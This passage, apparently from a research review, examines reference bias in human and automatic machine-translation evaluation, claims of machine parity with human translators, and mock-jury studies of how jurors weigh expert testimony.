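The two sets of scores were very similar, with a correlation of 0.885 for Chinese to English and 0.854 for English to Spanish, where 1 would mean a perfect match. When Ma and colleagues correlated the scores from the corrected versions with BLEU, an automatic measure that counts word sequences shared with the reference, they got only 0.399 and 0.588. People who read the reference for meaning evidently judged the translations much better than word matching did. The Chinese sentences were quite a demanding test,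 because Fomicheva and Specia had chosen all 100 for how much their references affected word-overlap scores.

In each language pair, one translation stood out because it scored well against the corrected version but badly against the reference. In the Chinese case, the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish case, the machine translated the English "A straightforward man" as "Un hombre sencillo" (roughly, a simple or unpretentious man), while the reference had "Un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues consider both correct. The judges couldn't have known this, because the two Spanish phrases mean different things and only the English word covers both.

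Ma and colleagues report no significant evidence of strong bias and say that a single case in each set is not enough to show it. Their paper is sometimes cited as evidence of bias anyway. *REBEAL*, for example, describes it as extending the earlier finding of bias.

No judges in the experiment scored the translations against the source, so it shows only that two kinds of monolingual judgment agree, and it relies on the corrected versions to make one of them trustworthy. The machine translations also varied widely in quality, and a high correlation is easier to get when some translations are nearly unreadable than when all are good and differ in small ways.

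### A larger test

Bentivogli and colleagues used data from a 2017 contest in which bilingual linguists scored the output of nine translation systems by Direct Assessment, both against the source and against a reference. The test set had 603 sentences from TED talks, translated from Dutch into German and from Romanian into Italian. Professional translators also corrected every output against the source.

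These corrections give an idea of how many differences from the reference a judge has to dismiss as harmless. Bentivogli and colleagues counted the word changes needed to turn each machine translation into its own corrected version and into an independent reference, as a percentage of the length of the text it was compared with. The figures were 30% and 66% for Dutch to German, and 31% and 62% for Romanian to Italian. So about half of the difference between the machine translations and the references was variation that a professional saw no need to correct.

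The scores judges gave with the reference followed the amount of correction less closely than the scores they gave with the source, which suggests that judges did not dismiss all of this variation. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with two measures of distance. For the first, Bentivogli and colleagues used whichever of the nine corrected versions of a sentence was closest to the output.

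| | Scored against the source | Scored against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch to German: distance from the closest corrected version | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Dutch to German: distance from the reference | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Romanian to Italian: distance from the closest corrected version | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Romanian to Italian: distance from the reference | 0.21 | 0.36 |

When judges had the reference, their scores were less closely related to how much correction a translation needed and much more closely related to how far its wording was from the reference. Bentivogli and colleagues conclude that reference bias affects human judges as well as automatic measures. The judges were bilingual linguists, so the bias does not depend on a lack of language skills.

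The result doesn't show why the judges went wrong. They may have reacted to unfamiliar wording, or they may have correctly read a reference that differed slightly in meaning from the source. The people who corrected the translations had also read the source, which would bring their work closer to the source-based scores in either case. The cause matters for improving the judging, because training might help judges who are distracted by wording but can't help those whose reference differs in meaning from the source.

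Fomicheva and Specia's statistics do not prove their claim of strong bias, but their practical worry largely stands. Monolingual judges can recognise many paraphrases, and averaging the scores of 15 or more judges gives a good picture of which translations are better. The reference still influences the scores of individual sentences. A contest can tolerate some of this influence because it averages over hundreds of sentences, and a reference that is unfair to one system in one sentence may be unfair to another in the next. These errors do not cancel if one system regularly translates in the same style as the reference translators. Someone who checks a single contract against a single reference cannot rely on such averaging.

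### Judging with neither source nor reference

A monolingual judge can avoid reference bias by working without a reference. Picinini and Castilho (2025) tried this in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. Four professional translators rated machine translations of travel reviews and eBay help pages from English into Brazilian Portuguese and marked the errors. They could read each document in full. They first saw only the Portuguese, and a week later judged the same texts with the English beside them.

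The average ratings hardly changed. When the translators assessed one system, they gave it 3.7 out of 5 without the English and 3.8 with it. When they compared two systems, they preferred the same one with and without the English, by a similar margin. Picinini and Castilho then reviewed the 333 reported errors and judged that 325 (98%) were detectable from the Portuguese alone. In a review of a trip to the Great Wall of China, for example, one system used three different Portuguese words for "wall", including the one for the wall of a room.

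The remaining eight errors were undetectable from the Portuguese alone, and six of them counted as major. In one, a "steep" mountain ridge became an "incredible" one. In another, a help page lost the sentence telling customers that they need an account to bid in an auction. Even a loosely worded reference would probably have exposed that omission.

The 98% is probably also too high for ordinary readers. It is the share of errors that Picinini and Castilho thought a judge could detect, and they decided this afterwards, with the English available. The translators worked from English for a living, so they could often guess the English wording that had produced an odd phrase. For example, one help page explained how to buy on eBay as a "hóspede", the Portuguese word for a hotel guest, and someone who knows English can see at once that the original word was "guest".

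Despite the similar averages, some translators' counts also differed widely with and without the source. For the weaker of the two systems, the translators marked an average of 43 errors in both cases, but one marked 29 without the source and 13 with it, and another marked 71 without it and 81 with it. The study used four judges and 124 sentences, too few to show how many of the errors marked without the source were false alarms.

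Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) object in principle to evaluating translations without the source. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, they distinguish fluency, which a reader can mostly judge from the translation alone, from adequacy, which is whether the translation preserves the source's meaning. On this definition, a judge who has only a reference measures how well one translation agrees with another. That agreement is useful evidence, but it shows adequacy only to the extent that the reference is faithful and complete.

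In the English sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," it is unclear whose proposal was rejected. Some languages let a translator keep this ambiguity, but a professional may still choose one reading and write that the proposal was Mohan's. If that translation is the reference, a machine translation that keeps the ambiguity looks too vague, and one that names Ravi looks wrong. One that names Mohan matches the reference, although nothing in the source supports that choice. A judge who can't read English could compare the two translations carefully and still not discover that the source was ambiguous.

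A judge who is shown the source may not use it. Gain and colleagues tested COMET, an automatic measure that takes the source, the reference and the translation together. They took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. Over 6,902 examples, COMET's average score fell from 0.88 to 0.84 with the wrong source, and to 0.45 with the wrong reference. Two other measures made more use of the source, and one of them relied on source and reference about equally for translations out of English. An unrelated sentence is a much cruder change than a loose paraphrase, so the test shows which text a measure relies on more, but shows little about how it treats ordinary variation.

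Gain and colleagues suggest that AI judges could assess a translation against the source before they see the reference. A person who can't read the source can't do that, but a second reference might give some of the same protection. If one professional had written that the proposal was Mohan's and another that it was Ravi's, the judge would at least know that it was uncertain whose proposal it was.

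## Translation after machines outranked the human reference

Comparing a translation with a professional's version makes sense if the professional translates better than the system being tested. Two results in 2018 made that less certain. Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity on Chinese-to-English news, meaning that judges' scores for its translations did not differ significantly from their scores for a professional's. In the same year, the best English-to-Czech system at WMT scored significantly higher than the human reference, although the organisers warned against treating this as evidence of parity.

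### Retesting the claims of parity

Microsoft's judges were bilingual crowd workers who saw single sentences in random order. In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues gave the same translations to two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers. These judges read the sentences in order and ranked the human, Microsoft and Google versions. On articles first written in Chinese, both groups put the human version first. The human version's lead over Microsoft's was large among the professionals (2.25 against 1.20 on a scale derived from the rankings) but not significant among the researchers (1.32 against 0.94). The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did (kappa of 0.25 against 0.13).

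The choice of text had also helped the machine. Half of the test sentences came from English news that had been translated into Chinese for the contest, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. On these sentences, Microsoft's system scored slightly higher than the human translation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Some of the human translations were also poor. One article originally said, "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). It was translated into Chinese, and the human translation back into English read, "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA." Both professionals ranked this version below Microsoft's. Toral and colleagues suspected an inexperienced translator or badly corrected machine output. A judge using this version as a reference might have marked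 a system down for correctly mentioning a loft.

Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, drew on the same rankings and added new tests with professional translators. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, the translators had no significant preference, choosing the machine's version 50% of the time and the human's 41%. When judging whole articles, they chose the machine's 37% of the time and the human's 52%. In one article, the system translated a festival's name as "Ullambana" in the first sentence and "Python" in the second. Someone who sees only the second sentence, and can't read Chinese, has little reason to suspect a mistake.

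Läubli and colleagues also bought a second human translation, from an agency that edited the English heavily to make it read well. In a sample of 150 sentences, 62 of the edited translations lost some meaning because words were missing, compared with 22 of the first human translations and 34 of the machine's. The professionals did not find the edited version significantly more accurate than the machine's, so a verdict of parity depended partly on which human translation the machine was compared with. The edited version could also mislead a reader who used it as a reference. It left out that meetings between two companies were recent, so the reader could think another translation had invented that detail when it was correct.

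### A second human translation loses marks

Microsoft's judges had the Chinese source text, but the judges in WMT's 2019 German-to-English contest did not have the German. They used Direct Assessment to score each translation against a human reference. The reference could not be scored against itself, so the organisers entered a second human translation. Facebook's system scored about as well as this second translation, which looked like parity with humans.

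In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral used BLEU to measure how much wording the three versions shared. The machine's version scored 35.9 against the reference, while the two human versions scored 21.9 against each other. The second human translation could therefore have lost marks for differing from the reference. Toral then asked two translators and one bilingual non-translator to rank all three versions against the German. The table leaves out ties.

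| Comparison | Translator 1 | Translator 2 | Non-translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation v machine | 46% v 34% | 57% v 35% | 19% v 66% |
| Second human translation v reference | 49% v 35% | 56% v 37% | 30% v 40% |
| Reference v machine | 39% v 40% | 42% v 46% | 22% v 59% |

Both translators thought the second human translation was the best of the three, so the contest had used a worse translation as the reference for judging the best one. Toral concludes that reference bias contributed to the claim of parity. That is plausible, but the non-translator preferred the machine even with the German text available, and WMT's crowd workers might have preferred it whatever the reference. Swapping the roles of the two human translations and scoring the machine again would have helped separate these explanations.

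Toral also retested two claims from contests in which judges had worked from the source text. The claim that machine translation matched human translation from English to Russian failed, since translators and non-translators both preferred the human version. For English to German, WMT had found the machine better than the human, but Toral's judges had no significant preference, which is consistent with parity.

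### Professionals who mark errors

Toral's experiments used a handful of judges. Freitag, Foster and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of translations from the 2020 contest in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). Professional translators read whole documents beside the source and marked each error, with three translators scoring every segment. A major error usually added 5 points and a minor one added 1. Human translations came first in both language pairs. In the Chinese-to-English pair, the two human versions averaged 3.43 and 3.62 error points per segment, and the best machine averaged 5.03.

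WMT's own ranking came from crowd workers who compared the Chinese-to-English output with a reference. They put the only human translation in the ranking last of nine, and overall their ranking of the systems correlated negatively with the professionals' ranking.

The reference was probably only part of the problem, since showing people the source evidently does little good if they lack the skill to use it. Freitag and colleagues had other crowd workers score the translations from 0 to 6 while seeing the Chinese source, and they ranked the same human translation seventh of ten. Professionals using the same scale ranked it second, just behind the other human translation.

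An English-to-German test supports the same conclusion. One of the human entries was a free paraphrase of an existing translation. WMT's judges, a mix of researchers and translators working from the source, ranked it last of ten, while the professionals ranked it third, above every machine. Freitag and colleagues think less expert judges prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. Most automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than WMT's human scores did, which made metrics look attractive as a cheap substitute, but most of them need a reference translation.

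### The reference loses its lead

In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim looked at contests in which annotators had marked errors in the human reference as well as in the machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. The exception was Chinese to English in 2023, where it ranked 12th of 16. In 2024, it didn't rank first in any of the three language pairs. It ranked second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish, and two English-to-German references ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

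Annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. This range partly reflects how strict the annotators were, since the pairs with the highest shares also had the most errors marked in machine output. Many of the errors were small. The Spanish reference averaged 0.55 error points per segment, or roughly one minor error every two segments, while GPT-4's translation averaged 0.12.

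Later results are similar but less uniform. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that professional annotators' judgments put the human reference in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. According to *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), machines have passed the human reference in accuracy, while human translation remains clearly more fluent. This is a disadvantage for someone who can't read the source and needs the reference mainly to check accuracy.

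### The ceiling

If a score measures only likeness to a reference, no translation can score higher than a copy of the reference. In a hypothetical example, a text contains 100 facts, the reference gets 90 of them right, and a translation's score is the number of facts on which it matches the reference.

| Translation | Facts right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 90 | 100 |
| A: no errors | 100 | 90 |
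| B: five errors, all of them also in the reference | 95 | 95 |
| C: five errors, all where the reference is right | 95 | 85 |

When translations are scored by their similarity to a reference with ten errors, a perfect translation loses ten points for correcting them. This scoring still ranks A above C, so an imperfect reference can remain useful for comparing systems whose errors are unrelated to its own. But it ranks B above A because B repeats half of the reference's mistakes.

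A reference that began as machine output is quite likely to share mistakes with the system being judged. According to WMT (2026), any references for that year's evaluation task will be machine translations that people have corrected, or that an automatic process has selected and reviewed. If a correction leaves a machine's mistake in place, any system that makes the same mistake gains an advantage.

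Human judges without the source can partly overcome this limit. They can tell when a translation reads better than the reference, but not when it is more accurate.

### Planting errors in the reference

Kim and colleagues also tested how flawed references affect automatic metrics. They took 705 English passages with good German, Chinese and Korean references, damaged the references in seven ways, and scored the same machine translations against both versions. The table shows how often a translation's score rose when the reference got worse. chrF counts shared sequences of characters, while XCOMET and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human judgments of quality.

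| Damage to the reference | chrF | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Fragments left in English | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Whole passage in a third language | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| A neighbouring passage in its place | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| A neighbouring passage added to it | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| A negation added or removed | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Names swapped for other names | 98% | 27% | 23% |

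Low figures here do not mean that a metric treated the translation fairly. The translation never changes, so ideally its score wouldn't either. When the reference was in the wrong language, chrF scores fell by an average of 40 points, which penalized sound translations for an error in the reference. Kim and colleagues count this fall as a success because it separates the clean reference from the damaged one.

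A swapped name is hard to detect because the sentence stays fluent and nearly everything else in it still fits the translation. Only the source shows which name is right. XCOMET's score rose more often when fewer names were swapped, from 9% of the time at the highest level of swapping to 38% at the lowest. Real references resemble the lowest level, since 87% of the segments with a marked name error have exactly one. However, "undetected" is a little strong for XCOMET and MetricX, whose scores fell slightly on average.

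Oddly, chrF scores rose by an average of 43 points when the reference had a wrong name, which should reduce its overlap with a translation that has the right name. In a German example from Kim and colleagues, the clean reference contains no personal name, and the "swapped" version adds one and rewords the whole sentence. If such rewording was common, it could explain much of the rise.

Damaged references also changed the order of the nine systems. Of the 36 pairs of systems, swapped names reversed six to eight under chrF, two or three under XCOMET and one to three under MetricX. References in a third language reversed three or four pairs under each of the two neural metrics, and the other five kinds of damage never reversed more than two. Wrong names should affect the order less in a contest with ordinary references, because they are rarer there. The three contests that label such errors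 separately had a median of about 24 per thousand reference segments, whereas Kim and colleagues swapped names in about half of their reference segments.

These experiments tested metrics, and no human judge scored a translation against a damaged reference. Native speakers only checked the damage, by comparing clean and damaged references alongside the English, and they preferred the clean one 99.8% of the time. A reader with only the damaged reference would probably notice that the names differed and then blame the translation.

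### Better references, or more of them

How well a reference works for judging translations depends on more than its accuracy. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, asked linguists to paraphrase existing German references as much as they could. Human judges rated the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the originals, at 82 against 85 out of 100. Yet BLEU scores based on the paraphrases matched human rankings of 22 systems more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.72 for the originals.

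This is because translators, like many machines, tend to follow the word order of the source. The longest matches with ordinary references were often stock phrases, such as the German for "he said", while those with paraphrases were more often about content, such as the magnitude of an earthquake. In one test of three systems, the system that people rated lowest got the highest BLEU score when the ordinary reference was used. With the paraphrase, the scores matched the order of people's ratings, but they were only 0.4 points apart. Paraphrasing a reference also presumably doesn't correct any mistranslations in it.

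Adding a second ordinary reference helped little, probably because the two translators shared the same habits. The rank correlation was 0.75 with both references, compared with 0.72 and 0.76 with one or the other alone. Choosing the better-rated reference for each sentence raised the correlation to 0.78, but someone who can read the source has to do the rating.

Adding references should help more with factual errors if the translators make different ones. In the invented example, suppose a second reference also gets 90 facts right and its errors are unrelated to the first's. Both would be wrong on only about one fact in 100, so translation A would match at least one of them on about 99. But B would do just as well, because its five errors still match the first reference. A careful reader could instead look up every fact on which the references disagree.

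### Working from the source

Judging against the source removes the ceiling set by the human reference, and the 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues suggests that it works well with professionals. But it takes a lot of scoring. They estimate that a reliable ranking needs about 950 scored segments per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English. The method also excludes anyone who can't read the source.

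An AI judge could read the source on that person's behalf, but it may be biased. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that uses no reference. The judge gave human-corrected machine translations the best average rank of all entries and ranked human translations made from scratch in the middle. The corrected translations may be better, or the judge may give higher scores to wording that stays close to the source. In the 2025 contest, one system came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues report that human judges rated it considerably lower.

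References still contain useful information, but it is hard to know when to overrule one. The title of WMT's 2025 findings on automatic evaluation includes the phrase "References Still Help". Kim and colleagues tried taking the lower of two XCOMET-type scores, one with the reference and one without. This cut the share of scores that rose after the smallest name swaps from 38% to 21%, but it did so by ignoring the reference in 55% to 80% of segments. A translation model given the same damaged references mostly disregarded the swapped names, so it should be possible to train a metric to check names against the source.

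### Entering the reference in the contest

Organisers can also hide the reference among the machine translations and have bilingual professionals judge everything against the source. Judges working this way ranked the reference eighth in Spanish. The check measures the reference's quality instead of assuming it, though it does not improve the reference. An organisation that relies on monolingual judges could pay for this check on a sample of its texts and stop using the reference to judge systems that beat it.

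A reference that is worse than a system overall can still expose some of that system's mistakes, because rank reflects average quality. Annotators found no error in 81% of the Spanish reference segments. If GPT-4 made a mistake in one of those segments, the eighth-placed reference could have revealed it to someone who knew no English.

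## Jurors weighing expert testimony

Jurors in medical negligence trials often have only the word of two doctors who disagree about whether an operation went wrong, whereas someone grading a translation against a reference can compare the two texts. Courts admit expert evidence because jurors and judges lack the knowledge to settle such questions. As Martire and van Golde point out in *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* (2026), courts then expect the same people to evaluate that evidence critically.

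Jurors have to judge expert testimony mostly by listening. According to *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility*, they get little or no opportunity to ask an expert for clarification. Lawyers question the expert instead, using the cross-examination that AI debate imitates. But *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court* notes that an expert typically knows far more about the subject than the lawyer asking the questions.

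The experts a jury hears are also a selected group. In the United States, each side chooses and pays its own. A party that dislikes one expert's opinion can hire another, and the jury usually won't know. Suppose one in five qualified experts would support a claim. A party that consults five experts has a 67% chance of finding at least one who does, and a party that consults ten has an 89% chance. The jury then sees one expert on each side, so the profession looks evenly divided.

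*The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) cites an extreme case from asbestos litigation. Radiologists working for the plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9% of the time, compared with 4.5% for a panel working for the defence. Lawyers also influence what their experts say. *How Experts View the Legal System's Use of Scientific Evidence* (Diamond and Lempert, 2025) describes an earlier survey of 85 expert witnesses, 57% of whom agreed that lawyers urge their experts to be less tentative.

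A neutral expert appointed by the court is the nearest thing a jury can get to a trusted answer, although Robertson and Yokum report that American courts almost never appoint one. This expert's testimony is only loosely comparable to an exemplar, because it gives the jury a conclusion about the case, while an exemplar in a negligence case would be something like a film of the same operation done properly. Since the neutral expert and the two partisan ones all answer the same question, a careful juror could still use the neutral testimony more like a reference, by looking for the points where a partisan expert departs from it and asking why.

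Researchers study how jurors weigh expert testimony mainly through mock trials, in which volunteers consider an invented or adapted case and give a verdict. The Jury Expert notes that these trials differ in whether the volunteers are students or members of the public, whether they read a summary or watch a video, and whether they deliberate as a group. The verdicts have no real consequences, and volunteers see an hour of material instead of days of evidence. A more serious problem for comparing jurors with other judges is that most mock trials have no correct verdict, so they can show whether an expert persuaded people but not whether people were right to be persuaded.

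### Neutral experts

In *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, Cooper and Hall (2000) presented mock jurors with a lawsuit over an injury in a car accident. Each side had a medical expert. In some versions, a court-appointed medical expert also testified and agreed with one side or the other. The plaintiff was always an individual, and the defendant was either an individual or a corporation. The mock jurors sided with the court's expert except when the expert favoured a corporation.

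Jurors who simply counted experts would have behaved in the same way as jurors who trusted neutrality, at least when the defendant was an individual. The neutral expert turned a tie into a majority of two to one, and the experiment had no version in which the third expert was another partisan. Cooper and Hall interpret the results in terms of heuristics, the mental shortcuts that people use instead of working through an argument. The corporate exception fits this interpretation, since the defendant's identity had no bearing on the plaintiff's injury. It also shows that a prejudice about who ought to pay can outweigh a neutral expert's opinion.

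Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, and got a different result. They showed 686 registered voters a videotaped re-enactment of a rape trial. Then 540 of them deliberated in juries, while 146 alternates gave their views without deliberating. The expert testified about either rape trauma syndrome, a pattern of psychological reactions to rape, or a polygraph (lie detector) test. The testimony was one-sided or balanced, and the expert was adversarial or neutral. A separate group heard no expert.

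Jurors gave neutral testimony no more weight than adversarial testimony. When the expert was neutral, jurors who deliberated were also less influenced by whether the testimony was one-sided or balanced. This is a poor way to use a trusted answer. If jurors had deferred to the neutral expert, they should have given the testimony more weight, and if they had studied it closely, its content should have influenced them at least as much as an adversarial expert's.

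The two experiments' results probably differ partly because the neutral expert had a different role in each. Cooper and Hall added theirs to a trial in which two doctors already disagreed, so jurors had an obvious use for a third opinion. Brekke and colleagues compared neutral testimony with adversarial testimony, so their jurors had no comparable disagreement to settle. The subjects also differed. Most people have no prior opinion about a stranger's injury, but many have firm opinions about rape and lie detectors, and they weigh the expert's testimony against those. A partisan expert may also be more interesting to listen to, because the other side is trying to find fault.

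In a Canadian experiment, by contrast, student jurors understood the science somewhat better when it came from a court-appointed expert than when it came through the adversarial system, though they still paid a lot of attention to the expert's manner. Together, these experiments don't support the common fear that jurors will "rubber stamp" whatever a neutral expert recommends. Jurors sometimes follow the neutral expert closely and sometimes treat the testimony much like anyone else's. *The effects of independent expert recommendations on juror judgments of auditor negligence*, by Grenier, Lowe and colleagues, examines the same fear in lawsuits against accountants.

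### Experts who don't know which side is asking

Robertson and Yokum tested a cheaper way to get a less partisan opinion. A litigant asks an intermediary for an expert, and the intermediary chooses and pays one without revealing which side made the request, so the expert doesn't know which side to please.

A national sample of 275 mock jurors watched an online video of a staged malpractice trial with one medical expert on each side. The researchers randomly presented one of the experts, or neither, as blind in this sense. When neither was blind, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. Jurors found a blind expert more credible. A blind expert for the patient doubled the odds of a negligence finding, which would raise the share from 46% to about 63%, and a blind expert for the doctor halved the odds, which would lower it to about 30%. The average award of damages moved by more than $100,000.

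Unusually for a mock trial, this one had a right answer, because Robertson and Yokum had written negligent care into the case. A blind expert therefore moved jurors towards the truth when testifying for the plaintiff and away from it when testifying for the defence, and both effects were large. The researchers assigned the blind label at random, so it carried no information about who was right. In a real trial it should carry some, because an expert who doesn't know the client has less reason to shade an opinion. Jurors who trust blind experts more would then be right more often, but they would be relying on how the court obtained the opinion and would be no better at assessing the opinion itself. The protection would also weaken if a litigant could order several blind opinions and show the jury only the most favourable.

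A follow-up, *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016), added group deliberation and a criminal case. Blinded experts again seemed more credible and substantially affected what civil juries discussed, although other facts of the case and jurors' cultural values also came up often. In the criminal trial, a blinded expert for the defence made acquittal more likely, but one for the prosecution had no similar effect on convictions.

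### Telling strong evidence from weak

Experts are divided on whether juries understand them. Diamond and Lempert surveyed three groups of scientists and professional experts, whose average ratings of the scientific competence of judges, lawyers and juries were slightly more negative than positive. In an earlier Iowa survey, 66% of the experts thought juries understood expert testimony, but only 32 of the 135 people invited replied.

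*Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony* (Eldridge, 2019) reviews psychologists' findings on jurors' understanding of forensic scientists. It was written amid a long dispute over whether experts should express the strength of evidence in numbers or in words. Numbers are easy to misread. *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors* (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1987 experiment in which participants learned that, if the defendant was innocent, there was a 2% chance that his hair would be indistinguishable from the culprit's. Some concluded that he was 98% likely to be guilty. But if 1,000 men could have committed the crime, about 20 innocent men would match as well as the culprit, so the hair evidence alone would make each man who matched about 5% likely to be guilty.

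Words have the opposite weakness because jurors may not notice the differences between them. Springer, of the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, describes an experiment in which conviction rates fell slightly when an expert called the result inconclusive. When the expert reported a match, the rates stayed about the same however strong the wording was.

Jurors who can't assess the evidence may judge the expert instead. *Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) summarises three experiments by Nicholas Schweitzer on fingerprint and bite-mark testimony. The examiner's experience appeared to influence jurors more than whether scientists had validated the method, although it didn't seem to change the verdicts. In another experiment, the examiner conceded that the analysis might contain errors. This led jurors to value the bite-mark evidence less but to find the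 fingerprint analysis more credible. Schweitzer suspects that jurors already trusted fingerprints and interpreted the admission in light of that trust.

Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* quotes the published account of this work, which suggests that experience reassures people when they can't evaluate what someone is telling them. Few people can interpret a validation study, so it is understandable that they are reassured by something anyone can grasp, such as twenty years in a laboratory, but an examiner can spend those years using a method that doesn't work.

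Some credentials matter less to jurors. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, ran three mock-jury studies with 1,853 participants, using a case based on a real murder. In the first study, participants read summaries of testimony from eleven witnesses, then heard from an expert who had matched DNA to the defendant. Across the studies, the researchers varied the expert's gender, whether the expert had a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, and whether the expert had handled the evidence personally. None of these characteristics consistently affected the verdict. The only consistent predictor was how satisfying jurors found the expert's explanation, which predicted how expert the witness seemed and, through that, the verdict.

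Jurors seem to respond more to what an expert says than to the expert's degree, which looks encouraging, but they can be satisfied by an explanation that is wrong. Gittings and colleagues chose to measure satisfaction partly because people know whether they feel satisfied even when they can't tell whether an explanation is right. In the third study, they tried to make the testimony more or less satisfying by varying its confidence, clarity and fluency, all of which a mistaken expert can have. The direction of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. Where the researchers measured satisfaction without trying to change it, jurors who already thought the officer guilty may have liked an explanation because it agreed with them.

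Likeability is a more obviously irrelevant shortcut for judging an expert. Younan and Martire (2021), in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, asked 456 people to choose between a death sentence and life in prison for a convicted murderer after an expert testified that he was likely to be violent again. The stronger expert was a forensic psychologist who had interviewed the prisoner for 15 hours, had a tested accuracy of 90–94%, and had independent specialists check the conclusion. The weaker expert was a psychotherapist with no experience of assessing violence, who had interviewed him for 30 minutes and had a law enforcement official on the same case confirm the opinion. Each expert was either friendly and modest or arrogant and rude, and the second study added a neutral version.

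People found the weaker evidence less persuasive, so they noticed the difference in quality. They also rated the unpleasant expert lower, whether the evidence was good or bad. But likeability didn't necessarily affect the sentence, which depended more on whether people thought the discipline was valid, the expert trustworthy, and the opinion clear and suitably cautious.

Younan and Martire had suspected that earlier experiments might exaggerate the effect of likeability, because participants read only a few lines about an expert's job and manner and had little other information to use. Some of those experiments also made the likeable expert more modest about the conclusion, which is a genuine sign of quality. But the unpleasant expert was still less persuasive when people had much fuller information, so thin materials can't be the whole explanation. The result on quality also needs some care,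 because the stronger and weaker experts differed in eight respects at once, and a juror who noticed only one or two of them would have preferred the stronger expert.

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene tested accuracy more directly in *Individual versus group decision making* (2017). They gave mock jurors two opposing experts, one with sound research and one with weak, and counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the expert whose research was sound. All the jurors heard lawyers question the experts about matters such as credentials. Half also heard a cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weak research. Individual jurors in this half were more accurate because they became more aware of the gap in quality between the experts.

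During deliberation, groups were more likely to reach the accurate verdict when the jurors who already favoured the sound expert talked proportionately more about credentials and less about the research. Salerno and colleagues suggest that talking about credentials persuaded the other jurors. The same remarks would presumably also help a juror who believed the weak expert to persuade others, so the benefit depends on who makes them.

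In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, Denne, Stolzenberg and Neal (2021) gave mock jurors expert testimony on why a child might withdraw an accusation of abuse. The substance of the testimony was similar, but its basis varied. One expert relied on published research, another on a syndrome that a clinician had proposed without scientific testing, and the third on personal experience and intuition. Jurors rated the research-based testimony as more credible and more scientific than the syndrome testimony. In the verdicts, the reported difference was between research and personal experience, with research leading to more convictions.

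In the first of Denne and colleagues' two studies, 270 people each read three cases, one with each kind of testimony, so they could compare the kinds, which real jurors can seldom do. Denne and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment by Smith and others in which people could tell strong evidence from weak when they saw it alone, but did worse when it was part of a whole case. People evidently have some ability to judge expert evidence, at least when the differences are large or someone points them out. It is less clear that they use this ability during a trial.

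### Sensitivity and scepticism

Telling jurors that expert evidence can be wrong may not help them recognise when it is. Researchers therefore distinguish sensitivity, which means trusting strong evidence more than weak evidence, from scepticism, which means trusting all evidence less. The made-up figures below show why only sensitivity helps jurors judge evidence better.

| | Sound testimony believed | Unsound testimony believed | Balanced accuracy |
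|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors without help | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Jurors who become more sceptical | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Jurors who become more sensitive | 80% | 40% | 0.70 |

The sceptical jurors accept less bad evidence than before, so they would appear to have improved if tested only on bad evidence. But their rejection of good evidence has risen by the same amount, so their balanced accuracy hasn't changed. Some legal systems might still prefer these jurors on the grounds that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, but that doesn't make them better judges of evidence.

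Penrod and Cutler (1989), in *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, applied the distinction to eyewitnesses. Psychologists know many of the conditions that make an identification less reliable, such as a disguise or a brief view of the face. When Penrod and Cutler varied such conditions in a videotaped trial, mock jurors were unaffected by them and relied on the witness's confidence, which is only weakly related to accuracy. An expert on memory can explain this without giving an opinion on the witness in the case, so the testimony is more like a rubric than a verdict.

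In their first experiment with such an expert, jurors paid more attention to the conditions and less to the witness's confidence, without becoming more sceptical in general. Later experiments showed that the effect depended on who called the expert. An expert hired by the defence made jurors somewhat more sensitive but no more sceptical. Opposing experts had the largest effects on both sensitivity and scepticism. A court-appointed expert only made jurors more sceptical, and instructions from the judge did not help.

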